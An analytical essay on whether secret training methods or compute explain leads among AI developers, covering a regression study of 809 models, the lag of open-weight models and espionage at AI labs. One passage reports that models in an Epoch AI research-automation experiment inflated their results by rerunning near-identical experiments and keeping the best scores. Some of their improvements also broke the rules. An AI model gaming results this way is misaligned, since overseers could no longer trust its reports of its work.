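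Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and at 14 points a year the closed models would need about seven months to gain that much. Individual models can also lag by more than the average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.0 on the September version of the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 210 days earlier. A range of four to seven months is a safer estimate for the lag than a single number.

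The true gap may be somewhat larger, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

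## How much proprietary knowledge contributes: the estimates of 2026

The length of a lead doesn't show how much of it came from secrets and how much from chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two statistically by comparing 809 language models that were released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used different amounts of compute. They conclude that compute explains most of the performance of the very best models, and that proprietary knowledge matters mainly for making small models better. But their method could easily miss a secret that lasted only a year, and GPT-4 seems to be absent from their data.

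### A regression on 809 models

The study measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, and adjusts each score so that random guessing earns 0%. The researchers then fit this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the adjusted score as a fraction. The left side is the score's log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 0.7 for 67% and 2.2 for 90%. C is training compute, calculated with the usual six operations per parameter per token. β is the change in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute, and β₀ is a constant.

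The period term stands for shared progress. It measures how much better models with the same compute did in each of two later periods than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The developer term gives each of ten major developers a fixed advantage or disadvantage relative to small developers. The model term covers whatever the other terms don't explain.

Mertens and colleagues call the developer term "secret sauce", but it covers everything a company consistently does better, including methods it publishes. DeepSeek's term, for example, includes the benefit of techniques described in its papers.

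Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 18%, or up to 34% when the researchers split the major developers' models by size. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%, and 32% to 47% of the differences were specific to individual models.

For the best models, the researchers also worked out how much each term contributed to the score. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2-70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% between the two:

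| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because the equation treats GPT-4.5 as an unusually inefficient model for OpenAI.

Proprietary knowledge mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, and developer effects contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. Nvidia made the most efficient model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute formula leaves out the training of the larger model, so some of the efficiency that appears to come from Nvidia's proprietary knowledge comes from uncounted compute.

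### What an efficiency advantage is worth

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. Suppose that one developer had kept all of that progress to itself. Its advantage would be:

0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 0.69

An increase of 0.69 in the log-odds doubles the odds, so a score of 50% becomes 67%.

A rival without those proprietary methods could get the same gain by using 7.5 times as much compute. GPT-4's final training run reportedly cost $63 million, so at that ratio, matching it with less efficient methods would have cost about $470 million. Google could have paid that in 2023, but Anthropic would have struggled to.

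A rival could also wait until its normal growth in compute made up the difference. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the training compute of OpenAI's best model grew about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 7.5-fold increase takes:

12 × log(7.5) / log(4.4) ≈ 16 months

If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, catching up would take 26 months. A secret that large could therefore sustain a year-long lead over a rival whose methods did not improve.

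Real rivals also improve their methods. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the US has about ten times as much compute as China and, as a result, a lead of about seven months in model capabilities. Compute growing 4.4-fold a year would take 19 months to close a tenfold gap. The comparison is loose, because the tenfold figure is for whole countries rather than single training runs, but it suggests that 16 months is too long for a 7.5-fold advantage, and six months would fit the Chinese case better.

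The efficiency gaps between leading companies also appear to be much smaller than 7.5-fold. The study's coefficients imply these advantages for OpenAI, with the time a rival would need to offset each one if its compute grew 4.4-fold a year:

| Rival | OpenAI's advantage in efficiency | Time to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2-fold | 1.5 months |
| Alibaba | 1.5-fold | 3 months |
| Google | 1.7-fold | 4 months |
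| Meta | 2.2-fold | 6 months |
| DeepSeek | 4.6-fold | 12 months |

Elon Musk's xAI comes out slightly more efficient than OpenAI, and Microsoft, which mostly trained small models, comes out about six times as efficient.

These estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the 95% range runs from a fifth to more than 500-fold. Mertens and colleagues normally counted a company as a major developer only if it had more than three models in the data, but they made an exception for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The data therefore seem to contain at most three OpenAI models. The errors may partly cancel in comparisons between two companies that both train very large models, but the paper doesn't report how precise those comparisons are.

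### The missing GPT-4

The study's data for its first period leave out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the middle of that period. GPT-4 was far better than Llama 2-70B, scoring more than 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would have been the period's top model. The study's account of the frontier therefore starts from Llama 2-70B, which used about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's compute, and omits the longest overall lead of those years.

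The equation can still predict GPT-4's score. GPT-4's extra compute alone should raise the score from Llama 2-70B's 30.2% to about 57%. If GPT-4's score were in the data, any excess over 57% would roughly measure what OpenAI's methods added.

The GPT-4.5 end of the comparison is also doubtful, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute. The study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and would mean that OpenAI's training compute had grown more than 14-fold a year since that model. At the earlier rate of 4.4-fold a year, GPT-4.5 would have used about a tenth as much compute. Compute would then contribute 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency would disappear.

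Mertens and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose data relied on LifeArchitect.ai. The top model was then DeepSeek-V3, scoring 73.2%, and compute accounted for 1.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds since Llama 2-70B. (The paper's table gives the total as 2.5, which is the figure for GPT-4.5, but the scores imply 1.8.) The main conclusion still holds, but because DeepSeek published its methods, this version provides little evidence about secrets at closed companies.

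A bigger problem is that compute seems to affect small and large models differently. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, even the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5-point improvement. Shared progress among these models was equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. This estimate is rough and rests on only 61 models, but it suggests methods may matter more at the frontier than the headline figure of 80% to 90% for compute implies. Most of that extra contribution would come from methods that several companies had.

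### Would a temporary secret show up?

The study estimates one fixed advantage for each company over the whole period, but most of the leads in question were temporary. Suppose a secret equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute helped only one of a company's five models, raising that model's log-odds by 0.69. The company's average would rise by a fifth of this, about 0.14, and the other 0.55 would count as an effect of that individual model. If rivals then learned the secret, their gains would count as shared progress, and very little of the secret's value would be attributed to the developer.

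Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the model term may include company innovations that change over time. That term is large, since even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap must come from specialisation, luck and errors in the compute figures, but the study provides no way to measure how much. The 14% to 18% attributed to developers therefore estimates lasting differences between companies, not an upper limit on what secrets contributed.

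The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries are versions of 211 base models. Because a fine-tuned version inherits its base model's compute figure, many of the differences in the data come from how people adapted the same model. Such data can provide a lot of evidence about models derived from Llama but little about how Anthropic trained Claude.

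MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't measure a lead in coding agents, video or the use of long inputs. Results were similar on a second benchmark, MATH Level 5. Compute accounted for about three quarters of the best models' performance there, and proprietary knowledge played a somewhat larger part in the gains. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. One of them is o1, whose method OpenAI hid. When the researchers added these models, compute still mattered most, but progress at the frontier depended on it less. One would expect this shift, since the o1 method is perhaps the best-known commercial secret of the period.

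Compute and knowledge may not be separable. The equation assumes that a better method multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same amount. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research finding that much algorithmic progress instead helps large models more than small ones. If so, the developer with the largest training run would gain the most from each secret, and a rival that stole the secret but had few chips would gain less. Mertens and colleagues looked for this pattern and found the value of additional compute had risen in the later periods, but by too little to rule out chance.

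Other research also lacks information from closed companies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued innovations and the compute needed to develop them, but it relied on open models and so missed any innovations that closed companies had kept secret.

### Can AI rediscover a method?

A secret method protects a lead only until rivals find it too, and AI models might eventually find it for them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October 2026, describes an experiment that tests part of this idea. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had access to the internet.

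The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, an attempt at a programming problem earns a single reward, which doesn't show which step was wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message that does. SDPO shows the model this feedback, compares what it would write now with what it wrote before, and trains it toward the version that has seen the feedback, so the model acts as its own teacher.

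Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours, or about $6,000 of computing at $2 an hour. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. Comparing results after similar amounts of time, and leaving out improvements that broke the rules, reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

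Both models also overstated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone.

Knowing the method was not enough to match its results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This part of the experiment is the most relevant to stolen secrets, because a thief who obtains a description of a method must still get it to work.

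Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it gave several models an open-ended research task without internet access. Some models did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning methods all resembled published ones.

In Epoch AI's experiment, two of the best models of mid-2026 could not rediscover one particular method on a small budget. This is weak evidence of how quickly a rival company's researchers would rediscover it, because they would have months, far more compute and colleagues who had worked on similar problems. They would usually also have a hint about which approach had succeeded, as DeepSeek did with o1, whereas the models had none.

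No human team worked with the same 3,000 GPU-hours either. SDPO worked well enough to be published, and nobody has counted the researchers who used a similar amount of compute and found nothing. A fair test would give several human teams the same task and compute, and most of them might well fail too.

The result may also become outdated quickly. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better at such work than they would have a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a related conclusion in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. If models learn to find new methods cheaply, keeping a method secret will protect a lead for less time. But the leader could use the same models to find its next method, so its lead wouldn't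 necessarily shrink.

### Secrets worth $100 million

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. The argument is that a method can take expensive experiments to find but be short enough that a spy would need to copy only a little text, rather than a huge file of parameters. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* reports that Amodei wanted the US government to help protect AI companies and to tighten controls on chip exports.

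Amodei has seen such secrets, unlike outside researchers, so his testimony is informed. He is also an interested party, because Anthropic would benefit from government protection. The request for chip controls suggests that he does not think secrets are enough by themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He argued that people underrate algorithmic secrets because the leading laboratories had published nearly everything until a few years earlier. If so, data from the years of open publication would be a poor guide to the value of secrets now. The Mertens study covers a period when OpenAI had stopped publishing, but most of the models in the study come from developers that were still publishing.

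Companies behave as if their plans and methods are valuable. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer after the company found a hidden recording device in a conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. According to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026), prosecutors allege that OpenAI used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and business opportunities. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that a training method was the target, since product plans and business deals are valuable too.

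Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, saw a different obstacle for rivals. Transformer quotes him as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later matched o1 on several benchmarks without having OpenAI's method, which fits his account. But Liang had reason to emphasise chips, because DeepSeek wanted to buy them.

Amodei's figure and the regression conflict less than they seem to. If a secret makes training 10% more efficient, a rival without it would have to spend $1.1 billion to match a model that the leader trained for $1 billion, so the secret is worth $100 million on that run alone. But by the study's main estimate, the secret would raise a score of 50% to only 50.8%, and a rival whose compute grew 4.4-fold a year would make up the difference in about three weeks.

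A leader with many such secrets would be much harder to catch up with. If their effects multiplied, 21 of them would make training 7.4 times as efficient, close to the 7.5-fold gain in the worked example. Stealing one secret would save a rival three weeks, while hiring an engineer from the leader who remembered most of them could save it a year.
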